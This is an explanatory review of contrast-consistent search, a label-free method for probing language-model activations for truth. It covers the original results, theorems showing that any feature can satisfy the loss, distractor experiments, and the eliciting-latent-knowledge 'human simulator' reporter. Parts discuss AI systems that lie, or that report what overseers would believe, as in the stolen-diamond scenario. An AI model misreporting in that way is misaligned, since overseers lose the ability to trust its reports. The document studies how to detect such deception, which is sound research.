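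The confidence term also pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, as Schouten and Bloem (2025) found in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They removed each term in turn while training probes on Meta's Llama 2. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both terms, 81% without the consistency term and 60% without the confidence term. Blocking the all-0.5 solution by other means did not restore the lost accuracy. Directions with high variation often separate the two halves of the pairs, because the researcher built the pairs to differ in truth. CCS therefore depends partly on truth being a prominent feature of the activations, which logic does not guarantee.

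To find the weights, a computer starts from random values and changes them in small steps that reduce the loss. Burns and colleagues did this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The starting point can greatly affect the probe's accuracy. When Schouten and Bloem tried 30 random starts, accuracy ranged from 49 to 90% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, although every probe classified about 99% of statements about the locations of cities correctly.

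CCS answers "yes" when the averaged reading is above 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out that this happens exactly when p₊ is higher than p₋. A p₊ of 0.52 and a p₋ of 0.48 therefore give the same answer as a p₊ of 0.9 and a p₋ of 0.2.

Fry and colleagues also advise against treating the readings as probabilities. They tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with an encoder, which reads text, and a decoder, which writes the answer. On one set of yes/no questions, 97.8% of the probe's answers were right when it used the decoder's activations and only 52.3% when it used the encoder's, even though its readings were much more confident with the encoder's.

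### Which side is "true"?

Suppose a probe swaps the readings in the first row of the table, giving 0.2 for the "Yes" half and 0.9 for the "No" half. The loss is still 0.05, because swapping the readings changes neither of its terms, but the reading for "yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.15. Training can therefore produce a probe that separates true statements from false ones perfectly but gives the true ones low readings and the false ones high readings.

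Burns and colleagues calculated a probe's accuracy with its answers as given and with all of them reversed, then reported the higher figure. A probe that was right 30% of the time would be reported as 70% accurate. This uses the labels, though only to choose between two options. It also raises the score that guessing would get. On a test of 400 questions, random answers would score about 52% on average, instead of 50%.

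Burns and colleagues also proposed a way to tell which group contains the true statements without using labels, by joining statements with "and". Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in group A and "22 + 59 = 237" in group B. If the probe has separated true from false, one of these statements is true and the other is false. The statement "cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must then be false, whichever part is false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false group. Joining the statements with "or" provides a second check, because the result must be true.

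Joining statements with "and" can show which of the probe's two labels means "true", because a joined statement is true only if both parts are. Negation can't show this, since it only swaps true and false. The proposal assumes that the model's activations also reflect the truth of joined statements and that the probe can detect it. Burns and colleagues described the method as possible "in principle" and did not report a test.

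Later researchers still used labels for this step. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) reported the higher of the two accuracies, as the original paper did. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) used labels from their training data to decide which way round to read the CCS score.

### How accurate the first probes were

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all small by current standards, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of a news story, choosing the likelier ending of a story and answering yes/no questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and phrased the questions in about nine ways.

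The researchers compared CCS with the models' own zero-shot answers. They took whichever of the two possible answers a model gave the higher probability, without showing it any solved examples. Some models were strongly biased towards one answer, so they calibrated the results by moving the cut-off until each answer came up half the time. Calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, partly because the datasets were balanced. The researchers also trained a probe with labels as an upper limit for CCS.

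| Model | Calibrated zero-shot answers | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five models, CCS was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, which closes about a quarter of the gap between those answers and the probe trained with labels. Most of the gain came from T5, without which the average would be just under 2 points. On GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the basic design of today's chatbots, CCS was right 61.7% of the time.

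CCS's accuracy also depended less on the question's wording. Its standard deviation across wordings averaged 3.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers. This may be partly because CCS trained on all the wordings of a dataset together. But the results on rewordings showed that accuracy can stay steady while the answers to individual questions change.

These results are good evidence that activations contain usable information about the right answers, and that researchers can extract some of it with very few labels. They are weaker evidence that the consistency requirement is responsible for this. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method with no explicit consistency term, which takes the difference between the two halves of each pair and finds the direction in which those differences vary most. It was right 70.1% of the time, only about 1 point less than CCS.

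Fry and colleagues tested probes with random weights, which averaged 63.9% accuracy over five datasets, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for probes trained with labels. They concluded that CCS succeeds mainly because of the contrast pairs, and that several different losses work about as well. Much of CCS's accuracy therefore comes from building pairs that differ mainly in truth and subtracting the averages.

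### Does CCS only repeat the model's answers?

Burns and colleagues wanted to find a model's knowledge even when its output is false, so they tested whether CCS could do more than recover the model's outputs. In one test, they used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They gave it product reviews with no words missing and put the word "positive" or "negative" near the start of the prompt, so that the model's output at the last token should contain little information about the sentiment. CCS still classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the outputs.

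The team also checked whether a probe had only learned a quirk of one dataset, such as which of the two answers was more often right. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, about the same as probes trained and tested on a single dataset. This is some evidence that the probes meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, which requires one method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. However, the team subtracted a new set of averages for each dataset.

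In the best-known test, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a series of questions with absurd answers before the real question. According to these answers, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955. Language models tend to continue text in the style it started in, so the team hoped the prefix would make them answer the real question wrongly too.

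With the prefix, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that the model had information about the correct answers that its outputs did not reflect. The accuracy of the other five models' answers changed by only about 3 points at most, and rose in two cases. On DeBERTa, the prefix reduced the accuracy of CCS more than that of the model's own answers, by 3.1 points compared with 0.8.

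Even for UnifiedQA, it isn't clear that the model was imitating falsehoods. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual. There is some evidence of imitation, though. Several of the absurd answers contained numbers, and when the model then judged film reviews, numbers became some of its most probable outputs.

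The stable CCS result came from the activations of UnifiedQA's encoder. With the decoder's activations, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. The encoder's activations were recorded while it read the question together with a proposed answer and the decoder had nothing to do. The model's own answers came from separate runs, in which the decoder had to judge the proposed answers. The test therefore shows that the encoder still carried information about whether a proposed answer was right. It does not show that the model had this information available when it answered wrongly, which "knowing better" would suggest.

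### What Burns and colleagues concluded

Burns and colleagues called their results an initial step towards discovering what language models know, as distinct from what they say. They argued that methods without labels were more promising than researchers had assumed, and that such methods might still work on questions too hard for people to check. For these methods to succeed, they wrote, the model must be able to judge whether a text is true, and it must actually do so while processing the text. They did not know when models meet these conditions.

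Burns et al. did not test contrast-consistent search on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test. They suggested that models trained to play games such as Diplomacy, in which players gain by deceiving each other, might provide one. Such a model could learn to lie convincingly and still represent the truth in its activations, where a probe might find it.

On newer models, CCS has been much less accurate than methods that use labels. Wen and colleagues, a team that included Burns, tried it on Meta's Llama 3 models. Even with the best layer for each task, its accuracy was 67% at judging solutions to maths problems and 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models the team trained on correct labels scored 78% and 92%. When CCS had to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful and harmless, its accuracy was 53%, hardly better than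 guessing.

Li and colleagues compared 16 methods for detecting false or unsupported answers, including CCS. On a small Llama 3.2 model, CCS ranked a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best method on that model, which also reads activations and doesn't need human labels, reached 75%. So the lack of labels cannot be the only reason CCS performed poorly.

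Accuracy alone doesn't show whether CCS finds a model's beliefs. The original datasets contained only questions whose answers people already agreed on, so a probe that tracked common opinion could have scored just as well. Burns and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the activations along the direction they found would change the model's answers, so their results don't show whether the model uses that direction. A low loss can't rule out that the probe tracks some other feature, because *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that for any yes/no feature of the questions, some probe that tracks it achieves the best possible loss.

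## Does contrast-consistent search find truth, or whatever feature stands out most?

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that any yes/no feature can satisfy the CCS loss, so a low loss alone doesn't show that the probes of Burns and colleagues track truth. In the paper's experiments, CCS picked out random words and a fictional character's opinions. Farquhar's team had hoped CCS would find a model's knowledge, so that they could build a deception detector that compared this knowledge with the model's statements.

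### Why any feature can satisfy the loss

Let h be any property that a question either has or lacks, with h = 1 if the question has it and h = 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe that gives the "Yes" half of each contrast pair a reading of h and the "No" half a reading of 1 − h:

p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h.

Since 1 − p₋ equals h, the consistency term of the loss is zero:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² = (h − h)² = 0.

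One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too:

min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

The averaged reading for "yes" is ½ × (h + h) = h, so the probe outputs "yes" for exactly the questions that have the property.

The property can be absurd. Suppose h is 1 when a question has an even number of letters.

| Question | Letters | p₊ | p₋ | Loss | Probe's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
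| Are cats mammals? | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | 14 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is Paris in France? | 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Is snow black? | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

This probe is always consistent, but it is no more accurate than random guessing. A real probe's outputs come from a sigmoid, so they can only approach 0 and 1, and the loss can only approach 0.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer a thousand yes/no questions, and only one gets every answer right. Each of them has a probe with a low CCS loss, so a low loss doesn't rule out any set of answers, even on the questions used for training. When a researcher trains a probe with labels, a low loss at least means that the probe fits the labelled questions.

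Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes whose loss is above zero. For any probe and any list of yes/no answers, another probe exists that has exactly the same loss and gives the answers on the list. To build it, they keep the original probe's readings wherever they already give the listed answer and replace each reading with 1 minus that reading everywhere else. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which lowers the combined score for "yes" from 0.85 to 0.15 and reverses the answer.

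The proof uses a slightly corrected loss. The original confidence term favours readings near 0 but not readings near 1, so a probe that had to give every text the same reading would minimise the loss at 0.4 instead of 0.5. The corrected term treats 0 and 1 alike. The conclusion also holds for the original loss, because swapping a pair's two readings reverses the answer without changing that loss.

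Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe. A CCS probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, so it can track the number of letters in a question only if some weighted sum reveals it. Even if the right weights exist, training may find others. The outcome depends on the model, the prompt, the starting point and the training procedure, and any of these could happen to favour truth. In a post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that if CCS does find knowledge, the logic of the loss is not the reason. Experiments are needed to test whether it does so in practice.

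### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: T5 (which Burns and colleagues had also used), a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla (a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters). They compared CCS with two standard methods that have no consistency term. Principal component analysis (PCA), the simpler method that Burns and colleagues had also tried, finds the direction of greatest variation. K-means sorts the pairs into two clusters by the differences between their halves. They ran each method from 50 random starts and reported the results of every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

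In the first experiment, both prompts in a pair contained the same film review, but one ended by calling its sentiment "positive" and the other "negative". The team then added an unrelated word to both prompts in each pair, using "Banana" for a random half of the pairs and "Shed" for the rest.

All three methods classified the reviews well from Chinchilla's activations, but adding the extra words reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%. PCA and k-means instead sorted the reviews by whether they ended in "Banana" or "Shed". CCS gave mixed results, but many of its 50 starts produced a probe that separated the two words perfectly. A probe trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

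The effect was not universal. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla because the right choice stood out more than the random word. CCS sometimes found the right choice and sometimes the random word. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was also more resistant to the effect.

This was a severe test because all the methods read the activations at the last token, which is where the extra word was. The experiment shows that CCS can follow an irrelevant feature, but not how often ordinary prompts contain one this strong.

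### How can a probe track a word that both texts share?

A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post, which also appeared on the forum LessWrong, questioned why training would lead to a probe that gives 1 to "Banana" and 0 to "Shed". Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so this probe would give them the same reading, and the consistency term of the loss would be 1, the worst possible value.

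One of the paper's authors replied that the probe tracks a combination of the extra word and the label before it.

| End of the text | Probe that tracks only the word | Probe that tracks the combination |
|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | 1 | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | 0 | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | 0 | 1 |

The combined probe reads 1 on one half of every pair and 0 on the other, so its loss is 0. Its averaged reading is ½ × (1 + 1 − 0) = 1 for a "Banana" pair and ½ × (0 + 1 − 1) = 0 for a "Shed" pair. This is the probe from the first theorem, with h standing for "ends in Banana".

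The reply raises another difficulty, because a weighted sum can't compute this combination from the word and the label separately. Suppose "Banana" adds *a* to the total and "Shed" subtracts *a*, "positive" adds *b* and "negative" subtracts *b*, and the probe adds a constant *c*. The two texts that need a high reading have totals of *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add to 2*c*. The two that need a low reading have totals of *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, which also add to 2*c*. The first two totals must be above 0 and the other two below 0, so 2*c* would have to be both positive and negative.

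The probe can work only if the model has already computed the combination and stored it in a separate direction. The author said the team had seen such directions when plotting activations, though the plots were not in the paper. The commenter thought models were very unlikely to represent such arbitrary combinations in general, but later looked for them in a Llama 2 model and found them in every case tried.

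Subtracting the average activations, which is meant to remove the effect of the endings, doesn't help, because it removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" but leaves the combination in place. A correction that removed every combination involving the label would also remove the information about truth that CCS needs, because whether "the sentiment is positive" is true depends on the review and the label together.

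### Alice's opinions

Few real datasets contain a distraction as artificial as the word "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues next tried a more natural one. Their prompt introduced Alice, an expert at judging film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, a sentence gave Alice's opinion, which was randomly set to positive or negative. The prompt ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

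On Chinchilla, all three methods accurately predicted Alice's stated opinion but not the sentiment of the review, and CCS no longer gave mixed results. A single mention of her opinion was also enough to produce this effect in the original T5, but the version trained to follow instructions needed several, such as "She says it's clearly positive", to show it clearly.

The probe may only detect whether two words match, so Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote against concluding that it found the beliefs of a character the model was simulating. The word "positive" or "negative" appears twice near the end of each text, once for Alice and once for the speaker. If Alice says "positive", the two words match only in the "positive" half of the pair, and if she says "negative", they match only in the "negative" half. A probe that gives 1 to matches and 0 to mismatches therefore has a loss of 0,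 and its averaged reading reproduces Alice's opinion without any representation of Alice.

The third experiment avoided this problem by leaving Alice's answer out. The task was to choose between two topics for a short text. Three solved examples came first, in which Alice chose correctly except when the topic was a company. The prompt explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "Company" even when it was the right answer. Half of the texts to classify were about companies, and the other half covered 13 other topics.

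On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on the other topics. PCA and k-means remained highly accurate on companies, so Alice's opinions clearly reduced accuracy only for CCS, the one method with a consistency term. This did not happen on the other models. On the original T5, CCS mostly learned whether a text was about a company, with or without the anti-capitalist examples. On the instruction-tuned version, every method stayed accurate.

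These probes can't have been matching two copies of a word, which makes the experiment better evidence about characters. But the prompt states that Alice won't say "Company" in the next example, so a probe that tracked which answer was likely to come next in the text would behave the same way as one that tracked her opinion. Neither would need to represent what Alice believes, because her wrong answers come from her politics and she may know that the text is about a company.

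Farquhar and colleagues also looked, without success, for signs that CCS would pick up certain mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance. They wrote statements that suggested the stance, but most of the resulting probes were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. Most of the team remained about 90 to 95% confident that CCS could discover the beliefs of simulated characters, and one member was 75% confident, but all were less sure than before.

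### Three ways to ask the same question

The fourth experiment added no distraction. Farquhar and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, paired each with a true or false answer, and asked whether the answer was true. They tried three prompt templates that a researcher might reasonably choose:

- The default template contained only the question, the proposed answer and the request for a verdict.
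- The literal template began with an instruction to take each question literally and research it carefully, "without falling prey to any common myths".
- The professor template presented the same instruction as one given to a Professor Smith.

On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default template and better with the literal and professor templates, especially for PCA and k-means. Because the literal template also helped, the improvement did not depend on having the model imagine a professor. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and the original T5 mostly performed at chance.

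Farquhar and colleagues go too far in arguing that the instruction is irrelevant and that a method that detected knowledge should give the same result with or without it. An instruction to avoid myths may change what the model computes, so that its activations reflect whether an answer is true instead of whether people often give it. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS could work only if the model evaluated the truth of the text while processing it, and a good instruction might make it do so.

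Farquhar and colleagues could tell which template worked best in the experiment because they had the right answers. Someone using CCS on questions that nobody can answer would have to guess which template to use. A low loss wouldn't show that they had guessed correctly, because a probe that tracks the wrong feature can also have a low loss.

### How much work do the contrast pairs do?

If consistency were the key to finding truth, CCS should clearly beat methods that don't enforce it. In the original results it barely beat PCA, and Farquhar and colleagues note that this led Scott Emmons to conclude that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance. On Chinchilla, k-means consistently did about as well as CCS, often with a higher average, and its results always varied much less from one start to the next.

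Farquhar and colleagues also compared the answers that CCS and PCA gave to individual questions. Two methods with accuracies A and B whose errors were unrelated would agree on a share of questions equal to

A × B + (1 − A) × (1 − B).

If CCS and PCA were each 80% accurate and their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of questions. They agreed more often than independent errors would predict on every combination of model and dataset. This alone doesn't show that they rely on the same feature, because two methods that both detected truth might also tend to fail on the same hard questions. The agreement is stronger evidence when combined with the random-word experiment, in which both methods switched from detecting sentiment to detecting the same irrelevant word.

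PCA has no consistency term, but it isn't blind to consistency. If s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the two halves along some direction, PCA looks for the direction that makes the average of (s₊ − s₋)² as large as possible. Multiplied out, this is

s₊² + s₋² − 2 × s₊ × s₋.

The squares are large when the scores are far from 0, much as the confidence term requires. The last part adds to the total when one score is positive and the other negative, much as the consistency term requires. Once a researcher has subtracted one half of each pair from the other, searching for variation already partly means searching for confident opposites. This helps explain why the exact loss matters so little. Fry and colleagues found that a different loss, at one setting, produced a probe with nearly the same weights as CCS. Schouten and Bloem replaced the gradual training with an eigenproblem, a standard calculation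 that gives the best directions in one step, and got similar accuracy.

Burns and colleagues had also noticed that the simpler methods worked, and that CCS often worked well with very little training data. They thought both results suggested that truth is a salient feature and therefore easy to find. Farquhar and colleagues agree that these methods find salient features, but argue that we can't assume truth is the most salient one. Their experiments show that adding one word or sentence can be enough to make the methods find a different feature.

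### Twenty directions with similar accuracy

Burns had also suggested that even if CCS found the wrong feature, a model would have few truth-like features, so researchers could check them one by one. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested how many directions would work as CCS probes. He trained a CCS probe on UnifiedQA or GPT-J, then a second with its direction constrained to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

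After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Roger concluded that at least 20 directions were good candidates for the model's beliefs. Mixtures of good directions were often good too, so there were even more candidates.

Burns replied in the comments that 20 directions need not mean 20 features. If every activation were 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones, any single activation would separate the two groups perfectly, and all of them would carry the same information. Another of Roger's experiments supports this reading. When he removed from the activations the direction that runs from the average of the false texts to the average of the true ones, both CCS and probes trained with labels dropped to about 50% accuracy. That one direction had contained everything such probes could use, although CCS had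 not found it.

Roger's 20 probes therefore show that CCS doesn't identify a unique direction, but they don't show that the model represents 20 different things resembling truth. To show that, a researcher would need questions on which the probes systematically disagree, such as popular myths that some probes classify as true and others as false.

Roger's other results are stronger evidence against the idea that CCS works because its probes are consistent. On questions outside the training data, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that gives 0.4 to every text. The probes often gave high readings to both halves of a pair, or low readings to both, but many of their answers were still right because an answer depends only on which half gets the higher reading. The low training loss was partly due to overfitting. A probe on GPT-J has 4,096 weights, and a probe with more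 weights than training texts can usually fit almost any set of answers. Burns thought that accuracy mattered much more than the loss, and noted that users could add the questions they cared about to the training data, since CCS needs no labels.

### Tests on plain statements and their negations

In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, CCS failed without any added distraction. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b using contrast pairs built from simple statements about science and companies, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probes reached a low loss, but their accuracy ranged from 50 to 57% across runs. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because CCS is scored using whichever of the probe's two readings is more accurate.

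| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average reading, plain statements | Average reading, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

At the last and fourth-from-last layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. They gave almost every plain statement a reading near 1 and almost every negated one a reading near 0, though only about half of the plain statements were true. At the eighth-from-last layer, the probe had learned some other feature that kept the loss low but was unrelated to truth.

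Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, and Levinstein and Herrmann did subtract them. It may have failed because the probes in the table were more flexible than the original ones. They had a middle layer of 100 units, so they could detect patterns that a weighted sum can't. The subtraction makes the average activations of the two groups equal, but the groups can still differ in more complicated ways. But Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy stayed near chance across the methods and settings they tried, so the probes' flexibility is probably not the whole explanation.

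Training probes with labels did not solve the problem of negation either. The labelled probes that had failed on negated scientific facts were only 43 to 56% accurate on negated statements about companies, and only 57 to 63% accurate after training on further examples, including other negated sentences. CCS shares this weakness. A researcher with labels can see that a probe is failing and add examples to correct it, but a CCS probe that detects negation instead of truth has a very low loss, so the researcher can't detect the failure from the loss.

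### What remains of the method

The theorems show that a low CCS loss does not by itself identify knowledge, whatever the results of particular experiments. A low loss and consistent readings are therefore very weak evidence that a probe has found what a model believes. Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS itself was unlikely to directly help make AI systems safe.

The more modest claim, that contrast pairs often expose features related to truth, has held up better. It explains why several methods reached similar accuracy on the original datasets. Roger found that one probe trained on all the datasets a model could solve was about as accurate as separate probes for each. The shared probe must have used something those datasets had in common, rather than a different quirk in each. That common feature could be truth, or it could be the answer most people would give.

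How well contrast-consistent search (CCS) works depends on the data as well as the model. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* confirms that the method can fail when "yes" and "no" answers are unbalanced. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and other methods on Llama 3.1. They added features such as unusual punctuation or flattery of the user's views at random to correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. The most salient of these features made the methods less accurate. Most methods also sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked for something else.

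Someone with labels can check for such failures and still use contrast pairs to study how a model represents truth. But CCS was meant for people without labels, who would have no way of noticing that a probe was sorting claims by the speaker's politics.

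## Would stricter consistency requirements single out the model's own beliefs?

Contrast-consistent search enforces only one logical rule, that "yes" and "no" can't both be right, and almost any feature of a question can satisfy it. True statements obey many more rules. For example, if "A" and "B" are both true, so is "A and B". Requiring all such rules at once might exclude every feature except the model's beliefs. The main objection is that any coherent person's opinions obey the same rules, and representing what many people think is useful to a language model.

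### What extra rules exclude

Rules about joined statements exclude arbitrary features. The probe that counts letters, for example, outputs "yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Can penguins fly?" But "Are cats mammals and can penguins fly?" has 31 letters, an odd number, so the probe outputs "no" and breaks the rule for "and".

However, logic only links answers to one another. If a researcher asks about two unrelated claims, A and B, and then about "A and B", there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of yes-or-no answers. The rule for "and" allows four of them, one for each combination of answers to A and B. Adding questions about "A or B", "A but not B" or any other compound still leaves four consistent sets. In general, n unrelated claims leave 2ⁿ consistent sets, or 1,024 for ten claims, and only information about the claims themselves can reduce that number.

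Burns expected more than one feature to meet the consistency requirements and proposed a way to choose among them. A researcher would find one feature that obeys the rules, then look for another whose answers don't correlate with the first's, and repeat this until no more turned up. Burns thought the list would be short, because working out what each of many people would say about every question is of little use to a model. For example, working out whether Bill Gates would agree with a statement is no use unless the prompt mentions him. Each yes-or-no fact about the right feature can halve the list, so three facts can narrow 8 candidates to one, and ten can do the same for 1,024. Burns guessed that one to three facts would usually be enough.

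One such fact could come from questions that a more capable model can answer but people can't. On these, a feature that tracks human opinion should read about 50%, while one that tracks the model's beliefs should read close to 0 or 100%. This test might work where people know that they don't know the answer. It would not work on popular myths, because people are confident about them, and it would not rule out a feature that tracks what a fictional character with firm opinions on everything would believe.

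In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar and colleagues agree that extra rules would probably remove distractions as trivial as "Banana" and "Shed", but they expect many other features to satisfy them. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Neither side has counted these features. The number may also depend on the prompt, since representing several points of view is more useful for a thread from a political forum than for a plain question about geography.

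### The human simulator

An earlier thought experiment shows why a model of another believer is hard to exclude. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible action, and people approve the actions whose predicted video looks good. But some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening, using situations simple enough for people to label correctly.

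Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own information about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. In simple situations the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

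Suppose thieves have taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, so the video still shows a diamond. One rule links the answers: if the camera shows the real room, the diamond is there.

| Does the camera show the real room? | Is the diamond there? | Allowed by the rule? | Who gives these answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Human simulator |
| Yes | No | No | Neither |
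| No | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| No | No | Yes | Direct translator |

The rule excludes one set of answers, but both reporters satisfy it. Adding more rules would not separate them as long as the simulated person is coherent. Christiano and colleagues assume a coherent person, who draws every conclusion from a single probability model of the world. Real people are less coherent, so a strict enough test might exclude an accurate simulation of one. It might also exclude the language model's own beliefs, if those are incoherent too.

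The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes a winning idea from a contest for ways to avoid the human simulator. It was a different kind of consistency rule, requiring similar answers for similar situations. Suppose thieves try to raise a screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays the same.

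The Alignment Research Center replied with a counterexample. If the predictor stores its information as something like sentences, adding "not" reverses the meaning with only a slight change to the activations. Two very different situations could then have similar activations, and the rule would penalise the honest reporter for giving different answers. Other entrants used consistency rules to stop a reporter from making up answers where people are unsure. Those rules do not determine the answers to questions that the video does not settle, including whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

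These worst-case arguments show that consistency can't guarantee an honest reporter, but they don't show that real models tend to become human simulators.

### Checking answers against several rules at once

Researchers can apply stricter rules to a model's answers as well as to its activations. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues did this for forecasts, using 380 questions about future events and 1,220 variants of them. For instance, they asked a model for the chance that over half of US senators will be women in 2035, and separately for the chance that half or fewer will be. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

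| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewordings get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts of totals and records move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last rule follows from Bayes' rule, and GPT-4 improved least on it. The percentages for this rule aren't comparable with the others because its score is the square root of the gap between the two sides. A gap of 0.04 therefore reaches the threshold of 0.2, whereas the sum of the probabilities of an event and its opposite has to differ from 1 by 0.2.

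Fluri and colleagues also told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations for rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the Bayes check did not improve. A model can therefore do better on one check without its forecasts becoming more coherent in general. This matters because developers can only train and test on a limited list of rules.

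Newer models do much better on the simplest rule. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, mention a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 gave a statement and its opposite probabilities that added up to almost exactly 1. Their own experiment tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of the 160 test cases had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In some cases, the labels were that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked which of the three applies.

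They took Qwen's probabilities both from the probability it gave to "yes" as the next token and from the figures it wrote when asked for probabilities.

| | Average distance from 1, statement plus negation | Average total for the three labels (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, next token | 0.293 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, written figures | 0.122 | 1.03 |

The two readings of Qwen were wrong in opposite directions. Its next-token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while its written figures favoured "no" for both in only 10 pairs and "yes" for both in 47. Some of the incoherence must therefore come from the method of reading, and a researcher who used only one method could mistake that incoherence for a fact about the model's beliefs.

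Coherence can also come from the software. When Li and colleagues asked Jev which label applies, its three probabilities always added up to 1, because Jev answers this type of question with a single distribution over the options. Any three positive numbers will add up to 1 if each is divided by their total, whatever the numbers mean. Coherence also did not guarantee accuracy. Jev's average error on negation was less than a quarter of the error for Qwen's next-token probabilities, but its top-rated label matched the reference answer in only 63.8% of cases, compared with 56.3% for Qwen.

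These results make it hard to identify a model's beliefs by tightening the consistency requirements. If the model's own probabilities add up to 1.14 instead of 1, a strict test would reject them along with those the model gives when imitating someone else. A tolerant test would accept them, but it would also accept an imitation of a fairly coherent person.

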